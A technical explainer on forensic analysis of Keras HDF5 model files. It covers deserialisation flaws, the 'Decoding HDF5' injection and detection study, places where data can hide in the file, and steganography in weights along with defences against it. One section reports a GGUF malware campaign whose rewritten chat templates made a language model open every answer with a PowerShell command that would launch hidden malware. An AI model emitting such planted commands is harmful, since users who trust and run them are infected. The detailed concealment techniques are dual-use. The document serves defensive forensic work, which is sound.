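# Forensic analysis of TensorFlow HDF5 model files: vulnerabilities, hidden content and detection tools

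## What does a TensorFlow HDF5 model file contain, and what happens when it is loaded?

TensorFlow is an open-source library, first released by Google, for building and running neural networks, and Keras is a Python interface to it. They can save a trained network as a single file in HDF5 (Hierarchical Data Format version 5), a general format for storing large arrays of numbers and descriptions of them. The file's name usually ends in .h5. People post these files on model-sharing sites and load other people's files into their own programs, often knowing little about who made them. Forensic analysis of a model file means finding out what it contains, whether all of its contents belong to a neural network, and what could happen to a computer that opens it.

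A neural network is a series of layers, each of which performs a fairly simple operation on arrays of numbers. A dense layer, the simplest kind, multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the kernel) and adds a row of numbers (the bias). Training adjusts these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. Kovelamudi and Chollet's *Save, serialize, and export models* lists four components of a Keras model: the architecture, which specifies the layers and their connections; the weights; the optimizer, which adjusts the weights; and the losses and metrics, which measure how well training is going. The optimizer also stores data of its own, which is needed to resume training where it stopped. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight.

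*Hunting Vulnerabilities in Keras Model Deserialization*, published by the AI bug-bounty programme huntr, describes a small network that takes ten numbers, passes them through a dense layer of 64 units (hidden_layer), and ends in a dense layer of one unit (output_layer). The first layer has 10 × 64 + 64 = 704 parameters and the second has 65. At four bytes each, the 769 parameters occupy about three kilobytes, and the averages kept by the Adam optimizer take up twice that. Useful models have millions of parameters or more, and training them can take weeks on expensive hardware, so people prefer to download a finished one.

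### The HDF5 container

An HDF5 file holds groups, datasets and attributes. A group is a container, like a folder, and can hold other groups. A dataset is an array with any number of dimensions. An attribute is a small named value, such as a version number, that belongs to a group or a dataset. Everything lies under one top-level container, the root group, so a path like /model_weights/hidden_layer identifies a location in the file, much like a path on a disk.

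*Decoding HDF5*, a forensic study of TensorFlow 2's model files, observes that the format guarantees only this hierarchy. The developer of each application decides everything else. A neural network's file can contain a group of weather readings and still be valid HDF5, and an examiner can only recognise the group as foreign by knowing what Keras normally writes.

On disk, the folders and arrays are stored as blocks of bytes that refer to one another by address. The *HDF5 File Format Specification Version 4.0*, last updated in May 2026 by the format's maintainer, the HDF Group, describes these blocks. A file's HDF5 content begins with an eight-byte signature, 89 48 44 46 0d 0a 1a 0a in hexadecimal, whose second to fourth bytes spell "HDF". The format allows other data before the signature, so software looks for it at byte 0, then at bytes 512, 1024, 2048 and so on. The signature is the start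 of the superblock, a short record that gives the width of addresses in the file, where the HDF5 data should end, and where the root group is.

Each group and dataset has an object header, which is a list of messages. A dataset's messages specify the type of number, the dimensions, how the values are arranged on disk and any compression filters. A typical group's header points to a heap, which holds the links to the group's members, and to a B-tree, which is a sorted index of those links. A dataset's values can be stored in one continuous run of bytes or in chunks, which are separate blocks that the library finds through an index and that may each be compressed. The file can also contain free space between all these blocks.

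Versions 2 and 3 of the superblock include a checksum, but version 0, which the specification lists as the default, does not. The checksum would not stop a forger, because the algorithm is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who edits the superblock can compute a new value.

### The layout of a legacy .h5 model

Keras documentation now calls a whole model in one HDF5 file "legacy". If huntr's small network went through the Keras 2 writer after some training, the file would look like this in outline:

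```
/  (root group)
|   attribute  keras_version      text
|   attribute  backend            text: "tensorflow"
|   attribute  model_config       JSON: the layers and their settings
|   attribute  training_config    JSON: optimizer, loss, metrics
|
+-- model_weights/                attributes: layer_names, backend,
|   |                                         keras_version
|   +-- hidden_layer/             attribute: weight_names
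|   |   +-- hidden_layer/
|   |       +-- kernel:0          dataset, 10 x 64
|   |       +-- bias:0            dataset, 64
|   +-- output_layer/             attribute: weight_names
|       +-- output_layer/
|           +-- kernel:0          dataset, 64 x 1
|           +-- bias:0            dataset, 1
|
+-- optimizer_weights/            datasets: Adam's step counter and
                                  two arrays for each weight array
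```

*Decoding HDF5* lists two groups and four attributes directly under the root of a TensorFlow 2 model file. An older version of TensorFlow's source code writes keras_version, backend, model_config and model_weights under the same names, so the pattern is also useful for old files. However, an untrained model has no optimizer_weights group, and a model with custom objects may legitimately have other structures. The file does not contain the training data.

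Keras repeats hidden_layer in the path because it creates one group per layer and starts each weight's name with the layer's name. pynote's *Keras*, a Japanese programmer's notes on the format, shows the same repetition in a handwritten-digit classifier, where /conv2d_1/conv2d_1 contains a kernel of 3 × 3 × 1 × 32 numbers and a bias of 32. The classifier's pooling layer, which shrinks its input and has no weights, still gets a group with an empty weight_names list, so an empty group is not a sign of tampering.

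The order of the names also matters. According to *save_model_weights_hdf5*, the manual page for the equivalent R function, layer_names lists the model's layers in order, and weight_names lists each layer's weights in order.

model_config contains most of what an examiner wants to read. It is written in JSON, a plain-text notation for nested lists and named values. In pynote's classifier, it starts with the class name "Sequential", which means that the layers follow one another in a single sequence, followed by one entry per layer giving its class name and settings.

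### What load_model does

A user loads all this with one call, `load_model`. The Keras 2 source file for the format, *hdf5_format.py*, shows the order of the loading steps. At each step, the program acts on certain bytes without checking them against anything outside the file, so an attacker would try to control those bytes.

**1. Opening the file.** Keras opens the file through h5py, a Python package that wraps the HDF5 C library. The library finds the superblock and starts following addresses, and it relies on the file's offsets, lengths and counts being correct. Keras opens the file in read-only mode, which prevents changes to the file but does not protect the computer.

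**2. Rebuilding the layers.** Keras reads model_config from the root group and stops with an error if it is missing. Otherwise it decodes the JSON and builds a model from it. Rebuilding live program objects from a file's contents is called deserialisation. Parsing the JSON produces only text, numbers and lists. The danger comes afterwards, when Keras uses a name in the text to select a Python class and passes the values next to it as arguments for creating an object of that class. For example, an entry with the name "Dense" and the setting "units: 64" produces a working 64-unit layer. Keras accepts the class names and settings as given at this step. The caller can also pass in custom_objects, a dictionary of extra classes and functions that the file can then select. The file therefore determines which code runs before Keras reads any weights.

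**3. Copying in the weights.** Keras copies the arrays in model_weights into the new layers. It relies on each dataset's declared shape and number type, the order of the name lists, and the Keras version recorded with the weights. A shape that doesn't fit its layer normally causes an error, but the shape and the layer come from the same file, so a match proves little. A header can also declare an array far larger than the file that contains it.

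The version record affects how Keras loads the weights. If it is "1", Keras rearranges many of the arrays. For an LSTM, a layer type for sequences, it merges twelve arrays into three. Separately, if an LSTM's bias has eight numbers per unit, the weights come from cuDNN, Nvidia's library for running networks on graphics processors, and Keras reorders them to suit an ordinary LSTM. An examiner who compares the weights in the file with those in the loaded model may therefore find differences that nobody introduced on purpose.

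**4. Restoring the training setup.** Unless the caller sets compile=False, Keras decodes training_config and uses it to set up the optimizer, loss and metrics. In this second round of deserialisation, Keras again trusts the names and settings in the file. If training_config is missing, Keras prints a warning and returns the model uncompiled.

**5. Restoring the optimizer.** If there is an optimizer_weights group, Keras copies its arrays into the new optimizer, relying on their shapes and order. If the arrays do not fit, Keras logs a warning and continues with a fresh optimizer. Someone who uses the model only for predictions might never notice that this part of the file was damaged or altered.

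Setting compile=False skips steps 4 and 5. It is a cheap precaution but a weak one, since step 2 still happens in full.

When loading the file, Keras looks up entries by name. The loading function never lists the contents of the root group, so an extra group next to model_weights causes no error or warning.

### The .keras archive and SavedModel

Keras 3, released in late 2023, is a full rewrite that, according to Keras, can run on JAX or PyTorch (two other machine-learning libraries) as well as TensorFlow. Its native format is the .keras archive, a ZIP file. In huntr's listing of the small network, the archive contains three files: metadata.json, with the Keras version and the date of saving; config.json, with the architecture; and model.weights.h5, an HDF5 file with the weights. The newer format therefore moves the JSON out of the HDF5 file, but the same C library still has to parse the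 weights.

An early Keras 3 version of the saving code shows how the archive loads. Keras reads config.json first and rebuilds the model from it, then opens the weights with h5py directly from inside the ZIP. The order is the same as for a legacy file, architecture before numbers. Three details of that code are useful to an examiner:

- The loader never reads metadata.json. An attacker could write any version and date there without affecting the model.
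- If the archive has more than three members, Keras unpacks the whole of it into a temporary directory, on the assumption that the extra members are assets such as vocabularies.
- The writer asks for neither chunks nor compression when it stores weights. A compressed dataset in model.weights.h5 most likely came from some other program, or from a layer with its own saving routine.

SavedModel is TensorFlow's own format, a directory of files, and Keras 3 uses it for export. Kovelamudi and Chollet explain that the export() function writes only the model's forward pass (the computation that turns an input into a prediction), which other programs can then run without the original Python code.

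| | Legacy .h5 | .keras | SavedModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | One HDF5 file | ZIP archive, or the same files in a directory | Directory |
| Architecture | JSON in the model_config attribute | JSON in config.json | Recorded TensorFlow operations |
| Weights | HDF5 datasets | HDF5 file inside the archive | TensorFlow checkpoint files |
| How Keras 3 writes it | save(), with a warning | save(), the default | export() |
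| Does load_model in Keras 3 read it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The Keras 3 documentation and early source code differ somewhat on the current status of .h5. In the documentation, *Whole model saving & loading* describes save() as producing a .keras file, with a path that must end in .keras unless the user chooses the unzipped directory (the default when saving to Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models). It gives no instructions for writing .h5. The early Keras 3 code chooses the format from the file extension and still writes .h5 on request, but prints a warning that the format "is considered legacy". When loading a model, it sends names ending in .h5 or .hdf5 to the legacy loader, while a SavedModel triggers an error message that recommends a different function.

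The developers still maintain the legacy .h5 format. According to the 2026 release notes, Keras 3.14.1 validates HDF5 content more strictly, and all of the stricter validation also applies to legacy .h5 files. New .h5 files will presumably become rarer, but a large number must already exist, because HDF5 was the default format in TensorFlow 1 and an option in TensorFlow 2, where Keras 2 used SavedModel by default.

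A .h5 file may contain a whole model or only weights. A weights-only file has no model_config, and load_model would reject it. Keras' *Weights-only saving & loading* describes a separate function, load_weights, that accepts both the current .weights.h5 files and older .h5 weights files, and copies their weights into a model that the user has already built. This skips step 2 and so removes the most direct route to running code.

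The program that opens the file matters as much as its format. huntr counts at least three versions of the Keras code: a copy inside TensorFlow that is due for deletion, the tf-keras package, and Keras 3. Keras still offers Keras 2 as tf-keras. A fix in one version does not automatically reach the others, so an examiner has to know which package and version the intended victim was running.

### Four kinds of risk

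**Embedded code** can run because the loader trusts model_config. A Keras Lambda layer runs an arbitrary Python function, and JFrog's *TensorFlow H5 model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* explains that this function can be stored in the file in binary form and run when the model loads. Keras's safe_mode option should refuse such models, but OSV's security advisory *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* reports that the legacy .h5 loader did not check this option.

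That flaw, like many others in this field, has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Each CVE is a public record of one software vulnerability, in a system that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, dates this flaw to 19 September 2025 and rates its severity as high. A CVE describes a weakness in a program, not a particular malicious file. A model can be dangerous without exploiting any numbered flaw, for instance when a user switches safe_mode off.

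**References to outside resources** need no code. An HDF5 file can read data from another file, so what looks like an array of weights may point to a file on the reader's disk.

**Malformed structure** is an attack on step 1. If the C library accepts a false length or count, it may read or write beyond the memory set aside for the data. The outcome ranges from a crash to the attacker taking control of the process. Any program that opens the file with the same library is exposed, even if it doesn't use Keras.

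**Hidden data** is the least noticeable of the four when the model loads. Keras looks up only the names it needs, so a file can carry a stolen document or malware in an extra group while the model loads normally and gives the same predictions. A successful load is therefore no evidence that the file contains only a model. The hidden material does nothing until someone extracts it.

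## What did the "Decoding HDF5" study find, and how far does its detection method reach?

Keras ignores extra datasets in a model file, so people will find them only if they look for them. Clinton Walker, Ibrahim Baggili and Hao Wang of Louisiana State University studied how to find them. They presented *Decoding HDF5: Machine Learning File Forensics and Data Injection* at ICDF2C 2023, a conference on digital forensics and cyber crime held in New York on 30 November 2023. Springer published the peer-reviewed paper in the proceedings in April 2024.

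Baggili had already co-written a paper on the wider subject with Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022). *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* examines what evidence an AI model leaves behind after something goes wrong. Its example is a hospital program that recommends for or against surgery. The program suddenly starts giving bad advice, and several patients die. One hypothesis is that somebody replaced the model, in which case a download command in the system logs might reveal the replacement. The paper lists .h5 among the file types that popular machine-learning software produces.

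*Decoding HDF5* examines the contents of TensorFlow models saved as HDF5 files. In its scenario, someone trains a model and saves it normally, then someone else intercepts the file and adds data to it before other people download it. The researchers were concerned that many users load models without checking them, that TensorFlow has no tool for checking them, and that HDF5 software has a history of catalogued vulnerabilities, some of which allow code execution.

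### Listing the contents

The researchers trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network common in image recognition, saved it through TensorFlow and opened the file with h5py. To list its contents, they used a recursive algorithm, meaning a function that calls itself. It starts at the root group with an empty text string and treats each object as follows:

- If the object is a dataset, add its name and shape to the string.
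- If the object is a group, add the group to the string, then apply the same two rules to everything inside it.

In huntr's two-layer network, for example, the function would go from the root group into model_weights and down through the two nested hidden_layer groups, where it would record a 10 × 64 kernel and a 64-element bias. These datasets have no children, so the function would then go back up and continue with output_layer. This produces a full tree of an ordinary model file without loading the model in TensorFlow.

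The algorithm as printed doesn't record which groups it has visited. HDF5 allows a group to link to one of its own parents, and a file with such a link would make the function loop until Python stopped it. The Keras writer doesn't create these links, but an attacker could.

The study's tool, MLT, consists of two command-line programs. The first, mlt.py, takes the name of an HDF5 file and prints its attributes as readable text, followed by the tree of groups and datasets. If the user also names an output file, MLT makes a copy and compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes, to confirm that it has not modified the original. This is useful in an investigation because an examiner must be able to prove that the data stayed the same during collection and analysis. Edwards and colleagues call this requirement authenticity and put it first among their five principles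 of digital forensics.

*Decoding HDF5* repeatedly describes the format as "obfuscated", which seems too strong. An HDF5 file is binary, so a text editor shows little of it, but the specification is public and any HDF5 viewer can display the same tree as MLT. MLT's more distinctive contribution is comparing that tree with what TensorFlow normally writes.

For that comparison, the researchers made a table of the six fields (two groups and four attributes) that normally lie directly under the root group. The table is a whitelist of permitted names, and MLT gives a notice if a file's structure does not match it.

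### Injecting a file

The second program, mlt_inject.py, takes an existing model file, a name for the new copy and a file to inject. It adds the injected file to the copy as a new dataset in the root group and leaves the original unchanged. It does not need TensorFlow.

In the demonstration, the researchers injected a Python script, hello_world.py, into a model that classifies handwritten digits. TensorFlow loaded the altered copy correctly, and the model behaved the same as the original. The script never ran and was only text in a dataset that Keras did not read.

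Files that contain null bytes (bytes with the value zero), such as PNG and JPEG images, need an extra step because h5py raises an error if a user tries to store them as text. The researchers converted these files to numerical arrays instead. They attribute the error to a ban on null values in HDF5, but the ban can only apply to text, since their workaround stores the same bytes as numbers. An attacker can therefore put any type of file into a dataset.

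The injected dataset disappeared when the researchers loaded the model and saved it again. According to the Keras 2 source code, when a user saves to a file name, Keras creates a new, empty HDF5 file and fills it from the model in memory. The injected dataset was never in memory, so Keras did not write it to the new file.

Copying, renaming or uploading the file does not involve this step, so the hidden data would survive. Loading and re-saving a suspect file to clean it is a bad idea, because any embedded code would run during loading, and saving over the original would destroy the evidence.

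The researchers call data that survives loading and saving "a more significant goal" for an attacker, but they did not demonstrate that data could do this. Judging by the source code, the data would survive only in something that Keras copies into memory and writes out again, such as the layer settings, the weights or the optimizer's arrays.

### File size as a clue

The study also tested whether a file's size could reveal an injection. The researchers trained CNNs on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures), and enlarged the networks by adding layers. The size of the saved file increased linearly with the number of trainable parameters, the weights that training can change. They also found a linear relationship for ResNet50, a much larger image network trained to recognise hand signs for the digits 0 to 9. Those files quickly reached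 hundreds of megabytes. If the relationship is this regular, an examiner can estimate how large a clean file should be and investigate one that is much larger.

*Decoding HDF5* gives no equation for either line, but a simple calculation comes close. A weight normally takes 4 bytes, and Adam's two running averages, which Keras saves by default, add 8 more. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 100,000 trainable parameters needs about 1.2 MB, plus a little for names, settings and headers.

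The study's plots are roughly consistent with this figure. The axes for the small networks run to 140,000 parameters and 1,600 KB, or 11.4 bytes per parameter. Those for ResNet50 run to 60 million parameters and 800 MB, or 13.3 bytes per parameter. The ends of the axes are only a rough guide to a line's slope, but 4 bytes per parameter would fit neither plot well, because the lines would reach only about a third of the way up. Optimizer data is therefore the likely explanation, though this is an inference from how Keras saves models. The study does not explain the slope or name the optimizer.

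If the inference is right, no single line fits every clean model. A model would take 8 bytes per weight if its optimizer keeps one extra number for each weight, and 4 if it keeps none. Users can also leave out the optimizer's numbers by switching off the saving function's include_optimizer option, which an early version of the Keras 3 code still passes to the .h5 writer. So a clean file with 100,000 trainable parameters could hold 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 MB of numbers.

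Frozen layers complicate the estimate further. Developers often take a trained network, freeze most of its layers and train only the last few on a new task. Keras saves the frozen weights too, but Adam keeps averages only for the trainable ones. A model with one million frozen and 100,000 trainable parameters would need 4 MB for the frozen parameters and 1.2 MB for the trainable ones, including Adam's averages. The 5.2 MB total would be more than four times what the trainable parameters suggest, even with nothing hidden in the file. An examiner would get a better estimate by adding up the sizes of the arrays the model should have, using the shapes in the listing and the optimizer named in training_config.

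The researchers argue that even a simple CNN with 100,000 parameters could hide several megabytes, but their own size test contradicts this. The table below shows how a 3 MB payload would affect models of different sizes, assuming 12 bytes per parameter and ignoring the small overhead.

| Trainable parameters | Expected size | Size with 3 MB added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 0.29 MB | 3.29 MB | 1,042% |
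| 100,000 | 1.2 MB | 4.2 MB | 250% |
| 122,000 | 1.46 MB | 4.46 MB | 205% |
| 60 million | 720 MB | 723 MB | 0.4% |

The payload would be obvious in the small models to anyone who made the estimate, but in a very large one it might be hidden by the normal variation between files. The study does not report how far its files deviate from the line, or how large an excess should count as suspicious, so we can't tell where detection would begin to fail. A short script like the one in the demonstration would be too small to notice in any of these files.

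An attacker could also delete the optimizer's arrays and add a payload of the same size, which would keep the file at its expected size. In a model with 100,000 parameters, this frees 0.8 MB, and Keras still loads the model for making predictions. The size test takes little effort and is worth running, but a normal result is weak evidence that a file is clean.

### The detection test

In the final experiment, the researchers injected data into the root groups of five files containing CNNs that had 24,000, 48,000, 68,000, 90,000 and 122,000 trainable parameters. MLT detected the injection in all five.

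The five-out-of-five result amounts to one test repeated five times, because the check compares a file's structure with the six permitted fields, and the number of parameters further down the tree doesn't affect the outcome. The result does show that the check works for its intended case, an unfamiliar dataset at the top level of an otherwise ordinary file.

The results table also lists no clean files. A program that flagged every file would have scored the same, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms. This is a serious gap for a forensic tool, because the principles Edwards and colleagues list include thorough documentation of all known errors in the process.

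The researchers acknowledge that untrained models and models with custom objects can depart from the six fields. Other innocent files can too:

- A fully trained model has no optimizer_weights group if its developer switched off include_optimizer.
- The Keras 2 saving function also accepts an HDF5 file that the program has already opened. A developer can use this to store a model next to other data, such as a set of measurements.

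The study does not explain how MLT handles these variations. A sensible rule would be to treat a missing optional field as normal and examine an unknown extra field more closely, though it might have a legitimate purpose.

### Below the top level

The researchers tried injection only in the root group, and their whitelist of expected fields covers only that level. If an attacker instead put a dataset called "notes" inside /model_weights/hidden_layer, Keras would ignore it there too, because it loads only the arrays listed in the group's weight_names attribute. MLT's printed tree would include the dataset, but a person would have to spot it because the whitelist doesn't cover that level. Spotting it is easy in a network with two layers and much harder in ResNet50, which has hundreds of arrays.

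The Keras 2 code suggests a stricter check. Every group directly under model_weights should appear in layer_names, and every dataset further down should appear in the weight_names list of its layer. An attacker could not simply add "notes" to weight_names, because Keras would then count more arrays than the layer needs and stop with an error.

This stricter rule could cause false alarms because of two quirks in how Keras saves files. Recent versions of Keras 2 add a group called top_level_model_weights, which is often empty and does not appear in layer_names. Keras also splits any list of names that exceeds 64,512 bytes, so a model with very many layers may have attributes called layer_names0 and layer_names1 instead of layer_names.

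An even bigger weakness is that the whitelist checks names, while an attacker can change what is stored under them. MLT prints model_config, but its structural check only confirms that the attribute exists and does not look for code embedded in the text. The check could therefore flag a harmless script in an extra dataset but pass a file that runs an attacker's code when loaded. Even specialists can overlook this possibility. Edwards and colleagues wrote that model files contain none of the programmer's code, but a Keras model with a Lambda layer does contain some.

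The researchers state that their method applies only to TensorFlow 2's HDF5 files and cannot verify whether the model's weights or the optimizer's data are correct. The first limit matters more now that Keras saves to .keras archives by default, because the table of six fields does not fit the HDF5 file inside each archive.

*Decoding HDF5* proposes future work on the formats of PyTorch, ONNX and TensorFlow Lite, three other systems for building or running models. It also recommends adding a content check to model registries, where organisations store versions of their models. Without this check, a registry may accept a file containing foreign data, and users may then trust the file because it came from the registry.

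*Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) describes a related attack in medical research. Hospitals sometimes let outside scientists train models on patient scans inside a secure system, but allow them to export only the finished model. In this attack, a dishonest scientist compresses the scans and hides them in the exported model. Li and colleagues note that extra entries in an HDF5 file would make it larger and might attract attention because they have no connection to any layer. Walker, Baggili and Wang used the same two clues.

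An attacker who knows about both clues has good reason to hide the data in the weights, where it needs no extra entry. Li and colleagues tested this kind of concealment with CT and MRI scans, using networks that outline structures in medical images. They also examined two countermeasures, adding random noise to the weights and training the model a little further before it leaves the hospital. Both can damage hidden data that nobody has detected, although the attacker can make the data more resistant to noise by stealing fewer images.

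## Where can data hide that a list of groups and datasets does not show?

*Decoding HDF5* injected a dataset that appears in any complete listing of the file. A more careful attacker could hide data in parts of the file that no listing covers, or inside the weights, where the listing would still look normal.

### Bytes that belong to no listed object

h5py and h5dump, a command-line program that prints an HDF5 file's contents as text, both start at the root group and follow its links. They show only the objects that those links lead to, and the file can contain plenty of other bytes.

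Some of those bytes can come before the HDF5 data. This part is called the user block, and the HDF Group's specification provides it so that people can add a description or wrap the file in another format. It has to end at one of the positions where the library checks for the HDF5 signature, so a 3 MB payload would need padding to 4,194,304 bytes. Addresses in the file normally count from the start of the HDF5 data, and the library adjusts them if that start has moved. An attacker can therefore put a user block in front of a finished model without editing the model. Keras doesn't normally write a user block, so a .h5 model is worth inspecting if its first eight bytes are not the HDF5 signature.

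A user block is easy to read once someone thinks to look for it. *HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) lists h5unjam, a dedicated tool for extracting the block, and notes that its text can also be read without any HDF5 software. For example, the Unix `strings` command, which prints the readable text in a file, would show a plain-text script but not the contents of a compressed or encrypted payload.

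Deleted data is harder to find. When a program deletes a dataset, the library removes the link and releases the space, but the old bytes usually stay there until something overwrites them. A closed file with superblock version 0 or 1 contains no record of its free space, so an examiner has to work out which bytes the live structures occupy and look at the remainder. Newer files can store an index of free space, whose blocks begin with the letters FSHD and FSSE. Another HDF Group tool, h5stat, reports the amount of free and unaccounted space, but not what is in it. Small gaps are normal, but a gap of several megabytes would be odd in a Keras model, because Keras writes the file in one go and should rarely need to delete anything.

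An object can also be intact but have no link. Object headers can record how many links lead to the object, and the library normally frees the object when this count reaches zero. Someone who edits the bytes directly could remove a dataset's link but leave the count and the data unchanged, and h5py and h5dump would then never reach the dataset. A search of the raw bytes may find it, since version 2 object headers begin with the letters OHDR. Version 1 headers, which files with the older default layout usually use, lack this signature and are much easier to miss.

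Finally, data can be hidden after the end of the HDF5 content. The superblock records the address where that content ends. If the address is byte 1,200,000 and the file is 4,200,000 bytes long, the last 3,000,000 bytes are not part of the HDF5 data. The library uses this address to detect truncated files, but extra bytes cause no error. It can also write new data starting at that address, so an examiner who opens a suspect file for writing could overwrite the hidden bytes.

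| Hiding place | h5py and h5dump | Byte-level tools |
|---|---|---|
| User block | Size only | Contents |
| Free space | Not the contents | Contents, once the examiner has worked out which bytes are in use |
| Object without a link | Nothing | Contents, if the examiner can find the header |
| Bytes after the recorded end | Nothing | Contents |

### A format description for GNU poke

Examining an HDF5 file byte by byte used to mean reading the specification alongside a hex dump. The HDF Group has begun to turn the specification into a form that a program can use, and chose GNU poke, a free editor for binary files, to do it. A user describes a structure once, for example as eight bytes of signature followed by one byte of version number, and poke can then display any part of a file using that description.

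The HDF Group's *SHAPE5* is the resulting set of descriptions. It is unfinished and so far mainly describes the superblock, the object headers and the messages inside them. Gerd Heber, who co-wrote the audit, was due to present it on 6 August 2026 at FOSSY, an open-source conference in Vancouver, according to The HDF Group's *Help shape HDF5 safety, security, and privacy* (2026).

The SHAPE5 tutorial gives an example of such an examination. The user reads the superblock at byte 0 and learns that the root group's header is at byte 48. Decoding that header reveals a link called DirectChunkData, which points to the dataset's header at byte 195. This second header contains the dataset's dimensions, number type and storage layout. The user also recalculates the root header's checksum and confirms that it matches the stored value. None of these steps uses the HDF5 library, so they can work on a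 file that the library fails to open.

The tutorial also builds an empty HDF5 file of 179 bytes, and even this file has room for hidden data. It contains a NIL message, a type of header message that readers skip, with 88 bytes of content. When SHAPE5 decodes the header, it prints the NIL message as empty whatever those bytes are, so an examiner would have to display the raw bytes to see them.

The HDF Group's *A Simple Blockchain in HDF5 and a Preview of h5explain* (2026) introduces two tools that build on the same work. h5explain lets a user move through a file's structures with commands such as `ls` and `cd`, and h5markers scans a whole file for signatures such as TREE, which marks the start of an older type of B-tree. h5markers is more useful for finding structures that nothing links to. h5explain has no command that lists unused ranges, so the examiner still has to work them out. Changes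 made in poke are written directly to the file, so it is safer to work on a copy.

### Trailing malware in GGUF files

Attackers have already used trailing bytes in another model format, GGUF. People use this single-file format to run language models on their own computers. The file starts with a header, a table of settings and a table of tensors (arrays of weights), followed by the weights. Programs that load the file read only the byte ranges in the tensor table and ignore everything after the last tensor.

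On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The word "victims" in the title is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and downloading a file did not run the malware.

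In the larger campaign, Mir2k, the attacker placed a Windows remote-control program after the last tensor in two models. One model contained the program in plain form, followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have found only filler. The other contained a compressed copy, which lacked the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises.

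The program needed a separate trigger, so the attacker used the chat template, a small piece of code in the GGUF file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. The attacker uploaded the models first and rewrote their templates on the day of the scan. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The attack depended on the model following the instruction and the user trusting the answer.

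Five malicious GGUF models were still online among 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 650,000. This rate is weak evidence of how common malicious .h5 files are, but HDF5 shares GGUF's weakness because its specification explicitly allows content after the HDF5 data. Safetensors, a stricter format for storing weights, prevents this because its loader rejects any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly.

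### Data inside the weights

An attacker can hide data without adding bytes by encoding it in small changes to the weights. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

Keras normally stores a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and 23 give the fraction, which contains its digits. The lowest bits of the fraction are like the last decimal places, and changing them hardly affects the network's output.

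Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the attacker replaces its lowest eight bits with the letter A, which is 01000001 in binary and 65 in decimal. The weight becomes 0.5 × (1 + 65/2²³), or about 0.5000039. Replacing eight bits changes a weight by at most 255/2²³, or about 0.003 per cent. A model with 25.6 million weights can hold 25.6 MB of data this way, a quarter of the 102.4 MB its weights occupy. Using 16 bits doubles the capacity but can change a weight by up to 0.8 per cent.

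The names, shapes and file size stay the same, so the structural check and the size test from *Decoding HDF5* would find nothing. A text search fails too, because three bytes of ordinary weight data separate each hidden byte from the next. To recover the data, the attacker's program reads the lowest eight bits of every weight in order.

Researchers have studied hiding data in a model's weights since at least 2020, when Liu and colleagues published StegoNet. They replaced the weights' low-order bits and also tried other methods, such as using each weight's sign as one hidden bit. In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui reported that low-bit replacement worked well in large models but made small ones much less accurate as the payload grew. They instead overwrote whole weights that had little effect on the result. This hid 36.9 MB of malware in AlexNet, a 178 MB image-recognition network, which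 lost about 1 per cent of its accuracy.

MaleficNet, which Hitaj and colleagues published in 2022, made hidden data more resistant to damage by spreading each bit across many weights and adding an error-correcting code, which is extra data for repairing damaged bits. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reported that even the simplest approach, overwriting the lowest bits of all the weights in a layer, could hide significant amounts of data in every model tested. It attributed this capacity to the number format, which stores weights more precisely than the models need.

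These studies don't cover an even easier hiding place in legacy .h5 files, the running averages that Adam stores for each weight. In a fully trainable model with 25.6 million weights, these averages occupy 204.8 MB, and an attacker could overwrite all of them without changing the model's predictions. Someone who resumed training might notice strange behaviour, but most people who download a finished model don't resume training with the original optimizer.

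### Detecting hidden data in weights

The simplest test is to compare the weights with a trusted copy of the same model. Without a trusted copy, an examiner has to judge whether the bits look natural. This is difficult because the low-order bits of trained weights look nearly random, as do compressed and encrypted files.

In *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (2023), Gilkarov and Dubin of Ariel University published the first method for detecting data hidden in the low bits of neural network weights. They warn that success depends heavily on the hiding technique and the amount of hidden data. A small payload in a large model leaves few altered weights to find. Their next detector, described in *Model X-Ray* (2024), uses few-shot learning, which trains a classifier from only a handful of examples. This suits the problem because collections of infected models are scarce.

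An attacker can also choose the hiding method to evade detection. *MEASER* (2025) describes an attack on large language models that spreads the payload across weights with large values, which masks the statistical traces. An existing detector missed the payload even when the attack used the fewest possible positions. According to the paper, such detectors are also impractical for models with billions of weights, because extracting the features they need takes too much computing power. A clean result from a weight detector is therefore evidence only against the hiding methods and payload sizes that its developers tested.

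### Removing hidden data from weights

A user can also try to destroy hidden data without first finding it. If the data is in the low-order bits, the obvious method is to overwrite those bits. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of disrupting a payload in four transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Two of the networks classified text and two classified images, and each had between 86 and 125 million weights. The payloads were a 134 KB malicious script and a Windows program of about 9 MB.

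The researchers' own method replaces the lowest 19 bits of each targeted weight with values from a Gray code, a number sequence in which neighbouring values differ by one bit. They then measured what percentage of the payload bits an attacker would still read correctly. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right, so a result of 50 per cent means the payload is gone.

| Treatment | Payload bits still correct |
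|---|---|
| GrayShield (overwrite with a Gray code) | 50.3% |
| Overwrite with one fixed pattern | 50.0% |
| Round the weights to 8-bit values | 50.1% |
| Fine-tune (train a little further) on clean data | 54.7% |
| Add random noise | 68.5% |
| Alter selected weights | 90.0% |
| Flip random bits | 97.3% |

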